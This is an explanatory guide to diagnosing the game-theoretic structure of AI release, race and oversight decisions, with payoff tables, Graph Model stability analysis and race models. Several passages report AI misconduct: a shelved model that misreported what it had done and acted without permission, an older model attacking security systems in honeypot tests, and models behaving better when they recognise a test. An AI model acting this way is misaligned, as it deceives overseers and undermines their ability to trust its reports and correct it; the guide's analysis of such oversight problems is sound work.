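# How to identify the strategic structure of an AI deployment or oversight decision

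## What a game is and why the kind of game matters before a decision

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties, each of whom takes the others into account. Mathematicians, economists and military planners developed much of it in the mid-twentieth century. People now use its vocabulary in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially to claim that AI companies or countries are in a race that none of them can leave.

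In that vocabulary, a *game* is any situation of this kind, however serious the stakes. Its *strategic structure* consists of the players, their options, their payoffs (how good each outcome is for each player), the information each player has and the timing of their moves. A *diagnosis* is a decision-maker's stated view of which strategic structure they face. Many people act on such a view without stating it. For example, they call a situation an arms race and then respond the way people usually respond to arms races.

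### A release decision in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead on tasks without asking permission. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave something up by not releasing it. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), neither the Journal nor the Washington Post had a new release date.

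Jain's reasons all concern the model, but the decision's value to OpenAI also depended on other parties. Anthropic and Google, its main American rivals, could use the gap in October to win customers, or could take the shelving as a reason to hold back too. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with both companies on a shared standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described as modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms. Cancelling the release might have made OpenAI a more believable partner in that work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given the US government's view on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) set his remarks beside warnings from inside the companies.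 Outsiders can only guess how much weight OpenAI gave to any of these parties.

### Decisions against nature and decisions against players

Decision theorists call a decision *against nature* when the unknown facts do not change in response to the decision or to anyone's expectation of it. A farmer choosing whether to harvest before the rain faces such a decision. OpenAI was mostly in the same position when it asked how often GPT-6.1 Astra would misreport its own work. More testing narrows the estimate, and OpenAI's release plans do not change the actual rate.

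A rival's release date is different because the rival can respond to what the developer does. Suppose that releasing is worth 0 to a developer, and that holding back is worth 4 if its main rival also holds back but −2 if the rival releases. (These numbers, like all the payoffs below, are invented for illustration.) From the rival's record, an analyst estimates a 30% chance that it will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.2 to the developer, so it should release. But suppose the developer publicly decides first to hold back, and the rival takes this as evidence that customers tolerate caution, which raises the chance to 50%. Holding back is now worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, so the developer should hold back. The developer's decision could just as well tempt the rival to release before anyone else does. If that lowers the chance to 10%, holding back is worth −1.4.

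The analyst's 30% was the wrong number for this decision because it left out the rival's reaction, though it may have been a good forecast of what the rival usually does. A *player* is a person, organisation, state or AI system whose choices respond to what others do or are expected to do. The same company can be a player in one decision but not in another. If a rival has already committed to an October launch and cannot back out, that launch is a fact to plan around.

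### The parts of a game on one table

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to *pause*, which means holding back for safety, or to *race*, which means developing or deploying at full speed. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A *payoff table* lists what each combination of choices is worth to each developer, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
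|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's *best response* is the option with the highest payoff for A, given what B does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, so it is a *dominant* option and A does not need to predict what B will do. The table is symmetric, so racing is also dominant for B.

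A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. We can find one by checking each cell for a player who would gain by switching. From mutual pausing, A would gain 2 by switching to racing. When one side races and the other pauses, the pausing side would gain 1 by switching. Only mutual racing is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to pausing alone drops from 1 to 0. Yet both players would prefer mutual pausing, which gives them 3 each. *Game Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, uses this gap between what is rational for each player and what is good for all to explain why AI races might continue even when every party agrees that they carry a high risk of catastrophe. The explanation fits this table, but whether it fits the AI industry depends on whether the industry's payoffs are similar.

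Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in a symmetric table like this one. T (temptation) is a player's payoff for racing alone, R (reward) for both pausing, P (punishment) for both racing and S (sucker's payoff) for pausing alone. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Only the ranking of the four payoffs matters for finding best responses in the table, so raising T from 5 to 500 doesn't change what A should do. Payoffs that give only a ranking are *ordinal*. When a player is unsure what the other will do and has to weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, so the payoffs have to be *cardinal*.

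### Five games from three comparisons

A player's best responses depend on two payoff comparisons: T with R if the other side pauses, and P with S if the other side races. A third comparison, R with P, shows whether the players would both prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing. The best-known two-by-two games differ in the results of these comparisons.

| Game | Usual order | Example (T, R, P, S) | Nash equilibria in definite choices |
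|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Both pause; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | One races, the other pauses |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 2, 3, 0, 1 | Both pause |

The table above shows a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a *stag hunt*, each player wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Doubt about each other keeps the players from the better outcome, in which both pause.

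*Chicken* is named after a contest in which two drivers head for a collision, each hoping the other will swerve. Both players get their worst outcome if both race, so a player who is sure the other will race does better to give way. Each therefore tries to look unable to stop. Journalists easily fall into describing events as this game. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and to blink first is to lose a game of chicken. In a stag hunt, the same pause would have been an invitation to cooperate. The pause alone doesn't show that chicken was the right description.

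In *deadlock* both players race and both prefer this to mutual pausing, so they have no failure of cooperation to repair, although third parties may suffer. Deadlock is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Anyone who values those things highly enough will rank mutual racing (P) above mutual pausing (R). OpenAI does not go that far, since the same statement proposes shared limits. In *harmony* pausing is the dominant choice for both players, so they need no agreement.

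Real players seldom have the same payoffs. If A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has stag hunt payoffs, A races whatever B does, so B's best response is to race too, even though B would cooperate if A did.

### What a single payoff changes

Keep R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and lower T from 5 to 2 for both players.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

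This is a stag hunt. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and mutual pausing has become one as well, since a player who abandons it drops from 3 to 2. T might fall in this way if a developer came to think that a model released while its rival waited would probably misbehave in public and bring lawsuits. (Such news would usually lower P too. If it pushed P below S, the game would become harmony.)

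The useful remedy depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing A that B will pause doesn't help. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so racing is better by 1 + *q*. The more confident A is that B will pause, the more A gains by racing. *Enforcement*, meaning a penalty that changes the payoffs, can help. A sure penalty of more than 2 on anyone who races makes pausing the better choice whatever the other side does. A penalty of 1.5 is too small and turns the game into chicken, because it lowers T to 3.5 and P to −0.5. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same average effect as a sure penalty of more than 2.

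In the stag hunt, *assurance* can be enough. Pausing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause too. The task is to show each side what the other is doing, and an agreement can hold without punishment because neither side gains by breaking it. A penalty would also work, but an institution that can punish a large company or a foreign state is far harder to build than one that can report on it.

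The order in which players move also matters, and a *game tree* shows it in a diagram with a branch for each option. If A chooses first and B sees the choice before replying, we can solve the tree by starting from B's move. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B answers a pause by racing (5 beats 3) and answers racing by racing (1 beats 0). A foresees getting 0 from pausing and 1 from racing, so A races. With the stag hunt payoffs, B answers a pause with a pause (3 beats 2), so A foresees getting 3 from pausing and pauses. One developer's visible pause can therefore lead both to pause in a stag hunt without a treaty, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives the other developer an advantage.

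Rivals could see OpenAI's decision, but it is doubtful that they would have seen it as a pause. Zeff reported that the company would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and IANS pointed out that GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. A rival could take this to mean that OpenAI was still racing with a different model.

Confusing a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt does harm in either direction. A player who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt pauses while the other side races, and gets 0 instead of the 1 that racing would have brought. If two players mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, they never try the agreement that would have held, and each gets 1 instead of 3. With these payoffs, the second mistake is worse. The first would be worse if S, the payoff for pausing alone, were much lower, for example because it meant a permanent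 loss of the market or of military standing.

Public statements often fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Bessent argued that China would not pause, but racing is the best response to a racing rival in both games. He added that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", which puts S very low, but S is the lowest payoff in both. Calls for everyone to slow down, such as the one Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* attributed to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, suggest, if they are sincere, that R is above P. That rules out deadlock but not the other two games. Those two differ in what each side would do if it were confident that the other had stopped, and hardly anyone in the dispute has to answer that question in public.

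### Two decisions that keep coming back

Most strategic decisions about AI have one of two forms. In the first, a developer (or a government acting for its developers) faces rivals and must decide whether to release, delay or pause. The players have roughly the same options, and the pause-or-race table is a reasonable first sketch.

In the second, an AI system or its developer faces an *overseer*, a person or body that checks it and can correct, block or punish it. The two sides have different options. The overseer chooses how closely to check, and the other side chooses whether to behave. Their interests also differ, because checking takes resources and a player who means to misbehave would rather not be checked. None of the five symmetric games fits this well.

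In September 2026, OpenAI was both a developer competing with Anthropic and Google and an overseer of its own models. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's safety account of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, describes "honeypot" tests, which gave a model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of the tests where it had instructions to develop exploits. Astra never did. If a model's conduct is a fact of nature, unaffected by whether it is being tested, zero attempts are good evidence of what it will do in similar conditions. But if a model can recognise a test and behaves better in one, it is a player, and the zero partly measures its skill at recognising tests. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe behaviour under the test conditions, not normal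 production use.

### The questions a diagnosis must answer

The steps below are in this order because an analyst can rank outcomes only for players already listed, and needs those rankings to identify the game.

1. Who are the players, and what can each of them actually do?
2. What does each player want, judging by conduct as well as by words?
3. Which game do those payoffs make, and how large an error in the estimates (of the chance of catastrophe, for instance) would make it a different one?
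4. Who knows what, and who knows that the others know it?
5. Do the players see the same game, or is each acting on its own picture?
6. Will the situation come round again? Fear of retaliation next time can make pausing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.
7. Where one player oversees another, how does the chance of an inspection change what the overseen player does?

Role-play and wargames come after these, because people acting out the parts sometimes make moves that nobody had put in the table.

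## Listing the players and what each can do

A party is a player if it can change the outcome and its choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A single chatbot subscriber isn't a player because one subscription won't change a lab's release plans. A chip factory that ships the same number of processors whatever the labs do can change a great deal, but it doesn't respond to them, so its output is a fixed fact of the situation. Kilgour and Hipel (2005), in *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, add that someone else's choices must make a player better or worse off. They recommend that an analyst who can't tell whether a party matters change the model, run the analysis again and compare the results.

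A list of players can easily leave out people who neither build nor regulate AI. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a developer, a regulator, a user and a "commentariat". The commentariat investigates the developer's claims and must choose between paying for an accurate verdict and risking a wrong one. It counts as a player if users act on its verdicts.

### When one organisation is several players

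An analyst can list a company as one player if its parts cannot act separately or all want the same thing, so one entry may be enough for a routine release. But in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. An analyst who had listed OpenAI as one player could not have described that dispute or predicted its outcome.

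States divide in a similar way. The political scientist Robert Putnam introduced the *two-level game* in 1988, drawing on his study of the 1978 Bonn summit. A government bargains with other governments at one level and with its own legislature, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a deal has to succeed at both. Suppose two leaders each want a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. One legislature would accept up to four months and the other anything from three to nine, so the leaders can agree on three or four months. If the defence ministry then persuades the first legislature to accept no more than two, no deal is possible, even though neither leader has changed their mind. An analyst who listed only the two countries as players might wrongly suspect one of them of bad faith.

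Kilgour and Hipel's main example combines some players and separates others. In 1991 a carcinogen was found in the groundwater that supplied the town of Elmira, Ontario, and the province's environment ministry ordered Uniroyal, a chemical company, to clean it up. The model treats the several local governments as one player. It lists the ministry separately, even though the ministry and the local governments agreed on the best and worst outcomes, because they controlled different options. The ministry could soften its order, and the local governments could support it.

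A list of players can leave out those who weren't invited to the negotiations. For example, a pause agreement between leading labs may not include developers who publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Suppose labs A and B agree to pause, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from before (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Each gets 3, unless an outsider, C, releases a comparable model, in which case each gets 0, as if it had paused alone. If the chance of that release is *c*, the agreement is worth 3(1 − *c*) to each lab, which is better than mutual racing when *c* is below two-thirds. At 40%, it is worth 1.8. But C may react to the pause, like the rival in the earlier release example. If C hurried to fill the gap and raised *c* to 80%, the agreement would be worth only 0.6.

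There may be many such outsiders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes. Most of the 72 probably had no chance of reaching the frontier, so they would not qualify as players, but one capable outsider is enough to spoil an agreement.

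### AI systems as players

An AI system can be a player even if it wants nothing in the human sense. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) points to pricing algorithms that learned, by trial and error, to keep prices above the competitive level. They did this without communicating, through prices that rewarded rivals for restraint and punished them for price cuts. Anyone who treated such an algorithm as a fixed rule would wrongly predict what happens after a rival cuts its price, so it is more accurate to model the algorithm *as if* it were strategic. The same applies to an AI system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

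Shaki and colleagues focus mainly on a different mistake, listing many independent players when one AI system advises them all. Online advertising already works somewhat like this, since a single buying platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same slot. In the paper's model, *guidance providers* such as chatbots each advise a large population of clients, who meet at random to play the same game. The providers are the real players, because clients follow their provider's instructions and each provider aims for the highest total payoff for its own clients.

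One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −2, P = −4 and S = −5. Without shared advice, everyone would race and get −4. If a large provider advises 90% of the clients and a small one advises the other 10%, the large provider does best by telling all its clients to pause, because they mostly meet each other. The small provider tells its clients to race, because they mostly meet people who have been told to pause. On average, the large provider's clients get 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, and the small provider's get 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Everyone does better than −4, but the large provider's clients do worse than the small provider's. In a game that rewards siding with the majority, the large provider's clients do better than the small provider's.

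In a game played once, shared advice creates new equilibria only if some provider advises clients in more than one role. If every lab consulted one AI system and every regulator consulted another, the game would have the same equilibria as it would without the advice. So an analyst should find out whether the same system advises both sides.

When the game repeats, providers can sustain many more cooperative outcomes if they care enough about the future. They can see what clients did but not whose advice the clients followed, so the proof relies on an elaborate schedule of random test moves to identify which provider broke an agreement. An outside analyst would have the same trouble identifying the players.

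Shaki and colleagues describe a possible future and make no claim about current systems. Their strongest assumption is that clients obey. To support it, they cite a study in which participants agreed with an incorrect ChatGPT answer in 9 of 13 cases, which is substantial deference but far from complete obedience. A chief executive deciding on a major release would probably defer less.

### From options to states

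Each player on the list needs a set of options. Howard's *metagame analysis* (1971) used an *option table*, which breaks a conflict into yes-or-no choices. The *Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, which Kilgour, Hipel and others have developed since the 1980s, adopts this table and assigns each option to exactly one player. It needs only each player's ranking of outcomes and doesn't require a fixed order of moves, so it suits disputes over AI releases, where nobody can measure payoffs precisely and each side decides when to act.

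In a simple example, the players are two labs and a regulator. Lab A can release or delay an advanced model. Lab B can release a less thoroughly tested model or not. The regulator can block A's release or not. That makes four yes-or-no options (A releases, A delays, B releases, the regulator blocks A) and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A must either release or delay, and can't do both, which leaves eight. In two of those, A releases a model that the regulator has blocked, which cannot happen. The remaining six are the *feasible states*.

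| State | A releases | A delays | B releases | Regulator blocks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | No | Yes | No | No |
| Only B out | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only A out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both out | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A blocked, B waits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A blocked, B out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The next step is to record which player can move the conflict from one state to another by acting alone. Suppose that neither lab withdraws a model after releasing it, and that the regulator can impose or lift its block only before A releases. A can then move from "Both wait" to "Only A out", and from "Only B out" to "Both out". B can release from any state in which it has not already done so, and no player can move the conflict out of "Both out".

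Each player then ranks the states. A would most like to be alone on the market, but it would rather both labs wait than both release. B's model isn't ready, so B prefers to wait whatever the others do, and it likes A to be blocked. The regulator worries most about A's model but would rather not have to issue an order. In the table below, 1 is a player's favourite state, and the last column gives the results of the stability tests.

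| State | A's rank | B's rank | Regulator's rank | Stable for all three players? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2 | 2 | 1 | General metarational only |
| Only B out | 5 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Only A out | 1 | 5 | 5 | Nash, sequential and general metarational |
| Both out | 4 | 6 | 6 | Nash, sequential and general metarational |
| A blocked, B waits | 3 | 1 | 2 | Sequential and general metarational |
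| A blocked, B out | 6 | 3 | 4 | Sequential and general metarational |

### Which states are stable

A state is *stable* for a player who has no good reason to leave it, and a state that is stable for every player is an equilibrium. What counts as a good reason depends on how the player expects others to respond:

- **Nash stability:** the player has no move to a state it prefers.
- **Sequential stability:** the player may have such moves, but the others could answer each one with moves that benefit themselves and leave the player no better off than before.
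- **General metarational stability:** as in sequential stability, except that the others' answers may also harm themselves.

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) gives exact versions of these definitions and a computer-checked proof that every Nash-stable state is also sequentially stable and every sequentially stable state is also general metarational.

In "Both wait", A can move from its second choice to its first by releasing. B could respond by releasing too, which would leave A with its fourth choice but would move B from its fifth choice to its sixth. Whether "Both wait" is stable therefore depends on whether A believes B would retaliate even though this would leave B worse off. If A believes this, it keeps waiting, and the state is general metarational. If A expects B to act in its own interest, A releases.

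In "A blocked, B waits", the regulator would like to lift its order and return to "Both wait". But A would then gain by releasing, leaving the regulator with its fifth choice instead of its second. The state is sequentially stable because releasing would be in A's own interest. For the same reason, the regulator keeps the block in place when B's model is out. In "Only A out", A has its first choice, B would lose by following and the regulator is too late to act. "Only B out" is unstable under every definition, since A gains by releasing and nobody can respond.

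The outcome changes if B's ranking shifts slightly and B would rather follow A's release than be left behind. Retaliation is then in B's interest, so "Both wait" becomes sequentially stable and "Only A out" stops being stable. To predict what A will do, the analyst has to find out how B ranks two states that have not yet occurred.

B is a player because A fears what B might do. If the analyst had instead left B out because, on its original ranking, B never wants to release, nothing would deter A, and waiting without a block would be unstable under all three definitions.

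The stability tests can mislead a regulator. In "Both wait" the regulator already has its first choice, so every definition classes that state as stable for it. But if A is about to release, the regulator would do better to block A now and get its second choice than to wait and get its fifth. The problem arises because the definitions compare moving with remaining in the present state, and the Graph Model has no rule for who goes first when several players could move. For every unstable state, the analyst has to ask separately who could act in time.

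The method also narrows the possibilities less than its precision suggests. The Elmira model has nine states, and three of them are stable for everyone under all the main definitions of stability: a continued dispute in which the local governments back the ministry's order, a compromise on a softer order, and Uniroyal abandoning its plant. This helps a negotiator who wants to know what to avoid, but it doesn't predict which of the three will happen.

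### What another competitor changes

In the six-state example, B's presence can restrain A. In most theoretical models of AI races, the opposite happens, though this result depends heavily on the models' assumptions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race between *n* teams to build AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Skill and corner-cutting both help a team win, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The *enmity* between teams, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting.

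Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium the two are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). (If μ is at least *en*, teams choose full safety.) If *e* and μ are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the harm its own AI would do.

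The effect can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ = 6. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a more recent model, also finds that having more firms can increase the danger. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe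 would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources can improve safety below this critical number and increase the danger above it, so a government that miscounted the firms could choose the wrong policy.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that two competitors are the most dangerous number and that further ones reduce recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in Polborn's every firm releases a product and the least restrained one determines the risk for everyone. With more rivals, loosening one's own restrictions a little is less likely to decide who wins.

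In Polborn's model the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × π/(1 + π/*N*),

where *N* is the number of players and π is what winning is worth to the most reckless of them, on a scale where a catastrophe costs each player 1. With π = 0.1, the pressure is 0.024 for two players and 0.022 for three. But if the third player values winning twice as much, π becomes 0.2 and the pressure rises to 0.042. Adding a player lowers the danger only if the newcomer is not much more reckless than those already there, so the most reckless player is the worst one to leave off the list.

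Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit. The competitors may deploy too early, because the first to market gains a lasting advantage. They may also hold back too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experience whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the competitors shift from deploying too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, no firm would deploy early, whether the firms compete or maximise joint profit.

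This is all theory, and it doesn't settle how many labs would be safest. But it gives an analyst three things to find out about a newcomer: how much it values winning, whether it brings its own resources or takes a share of a fixed pool, and whether it could cause a catastrophe without winning.

### Signs of a missing player or option

If something happens that nobody on the list could have done, the list is incomplete. Suppose A releases its model and a month later the regulator orders it off the market. The conflict has moved from "Only A out" to "A blocked, B waits", a move that no player in the six-state model can make, because the analyst overlooked the regulator's power to recall a model.

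Adding that power changes the results a good deal. "Only A out" and "Both out", which were stable under every definition, become unstable because the regulator gains by ordering a recall. "Both wait" becomes sequentially stable, since A now expects that a release would leave it blocked, which it likes less than waiting freely. (If A had published its model's weights, a recall would achieve little, and the original model would be closer to the truth.)

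Other signs are more ambiguous. If B releases even though the analyst ranked waiting higher for B, the ranking may be wrong, or an investor with the power to overrule B's managers may belong on the list. A single surprise could also be a mistake by B, but if B keeps doing it, the analyst should look for whoever is making the decision. If a situation persists when the analysis predicted it would change, an unlisted player may hold a veto, as the legislatures do in a two-level game.

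An analyst may also suspect that a player has an option without being able to confirm it. Kato's version of the Graph Model allows four entries for each option instead of two: yes, no, conflicting evidence and unknown. This distinguishes "the regulator will not recall the model" from "nobody knows whether it can". But it makes the table much larger, because four options then have 256 combinations instead of 16. For a small model, it is easier to run the analysis twice, with and without the doubtful option. Here the two runs give different results for whether A would hold back without a block, so the regulator should ask its lawyers about recall powers before deciding whether to issue a block.

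## Finding out what each player wants

In the six-state example, lab A's decision depended on how lab B ranked two states that had not yet occurred. An analyst who needs such a ranking can ask B or people who know B well, read B's published policies, or infer the ranking from B's past decisions. Any of these methods can give a wrong answer, and B may be trying to mislead the analyst.

### Rankings and sizes

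An analyst needs the sizes of payoffs, not just their ranking, when a player has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. In the earlier stag hunt (T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a player should pause if *q*, the chance that the other side pauses, is above 50%. If S is −8 instead, the ranking stays the same, but the expected payoff is 3*q* − 8(1 − *q*) from pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so the player should pause only if *q* is above 90%.

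The simplest way to get a ranking is *pairwise comparison*, which means describing two outcomes and asking which one the player would rather have. The four outcomes of the pause-or-race table make six pairs. Three of them (T with R, P with S, and R with P) identify the game, and the rest are useful as checks. If someone prefers racing alone to mutual pausing, mutual pausing to mutual racing, and mutual racing to racing alone, their answers can't form a ranking. Either one of the answers is wrong or the person pictured an outcome differently from one question to the next. Concrete descriptions help the person picture the same outcome each time. "We ship in October and they wait until March" is less open to interpretation than "we race and they pause".

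The analyst measures the sizes of the payoffs using *indifference between gambles*, a method based on the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The analyst gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, which are T and S for an executive with prisoner's dilemma preferences. The analyst then offers a choice between mutual pausing (R) for certain and a gamble between T and S, and varies the probability of T until the executive has no preference. If that happens at 60%, R is worth 0.6. If the same procedure for mutual racing (P) ends at 20%, P is worth 0.2. Multiplying all four values by five gives the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0.

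One way to check the answers is to ask whether the executive prefers R for certain or an even chance of T or P. On these values the executive should have no preference, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the value of R. An executive who insists on an 80% chance of T before giving up R has not given usable numbers. Inconsistencies like this are common because people tend to put extra weight on certainty, so comparing one gamble with another, instead of with a sure thing, helps.

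The method works badly if the worst outcome is a global catastrophe. Suppose an executive would accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe to move from mutual pausing to racing alone. On a scale with catastrophe at 0 and T at 1, R is then 0.9999. An executive whose limit was 1 in 1,000 would put R at 0.999, which makes the gap between T and R ten times as large. Few people can tell such small risks apart intuitively. It is safer to elicit the payoffs without catastrophe and account for its probability and severity afterwards.

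Each player's payoffs have their own scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, so a payoff of 3 for both A and B does not mean that they gain equally.

A rival will seldom agree to an interview about its preferences, and may lie if it does, so analysts usually use *structured expert judgement* instead. The analyst gives several people who know the rival, such as former employees, investors or regulators, the same written descriptions of the outcomes and asks which the rival would prefer. They answer privately, see one another's answers and reasons without names, discuss them and then answer privately again. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do well. Good test questions about motives are hard to write, and an expert who can predict a rival's release dates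 may still misunderstand its reasons for releasing.

Averaging the experts' payoffs can produce a game that none of them believes in. Suppose one expert thinks a rival has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 (for T, R, P and S), and another thinks it has the harmony payoffs 2, 3, 0 and 1.5 on the same scale. The averages are 3.5, 3, 0.5 and 0.75, which are chicken payoffs. The analyst should keep both games and give each a probability.

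### Five factors behind a decision to pause

Executives and experts give better answers to specific questions than to "what do you want?". Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, supply a good set. They studied when an AI company would invest in safety even though its rivals might not. In the notation used here, a company should pause if

*q*R + (1 − *q*)S > *q*T + (1 − *q*)P.

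Each of their five factors changes one part of this condition.

| Factor | Favours pausing | What to ask about a developer |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *q* | Does it expect its rivals to hold back? |
| Shared upside | Higher R | What would it gain if the whole industry were careful? |
| Low exposure | Higher S | What would it lose by being the only one to wait? |
| Low advantage | Lower T | How much is a lead worth, and how long would it last? |
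| Shared downside | Lower P | How badly would it suffer if everyone cut corners? |

One fact can change several answers. If customers could tell safe AI products from unsafe ones, they would pay less to a developer that cut corners, which would lower T and P, and more to a careful one, which would raise R and S. Modest changes of this kind might turn the prisoner's dilemma into harmony, with T = 3.5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = 0.5. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge a complex AI system this well, so an analyst should find out what the customers know.

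T is easy to overestimate. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and often faces clearer rules. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for the first mover and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. They also expect T to be higher when the leading companies are close together.

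They often assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, but it lets them consider a worst case. A payoff table for a real developer should include whatever else its leaders and staff care about, such as not harming people.

Askell and colleagues define low exposure to mean either that pausing alone would do little harm or that it is unlikely to happen. The condition above already accounts for the likelihood through 1 − *q*, so S should measure only how good or bad the outcome would be. Trust does not always favour pausing. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games like chicken, where confidence that the other driver will swerve is a reason to keep going. The exception should also cover some prisoner's dilemmas, because trust strengthens the case for pausing only if P − S is larger than T − R. With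 payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P − S is 1 and T − R is 2, so trust weakens the case.

### Reading preferences from published policies

AI companies publish frameworks that set out how they will handle dangerous models. These help an analyst because some clauses cover situations that have not happened yet, including misconduct by a rival.

One such clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what happened, and only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with new laws in mind, still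 describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

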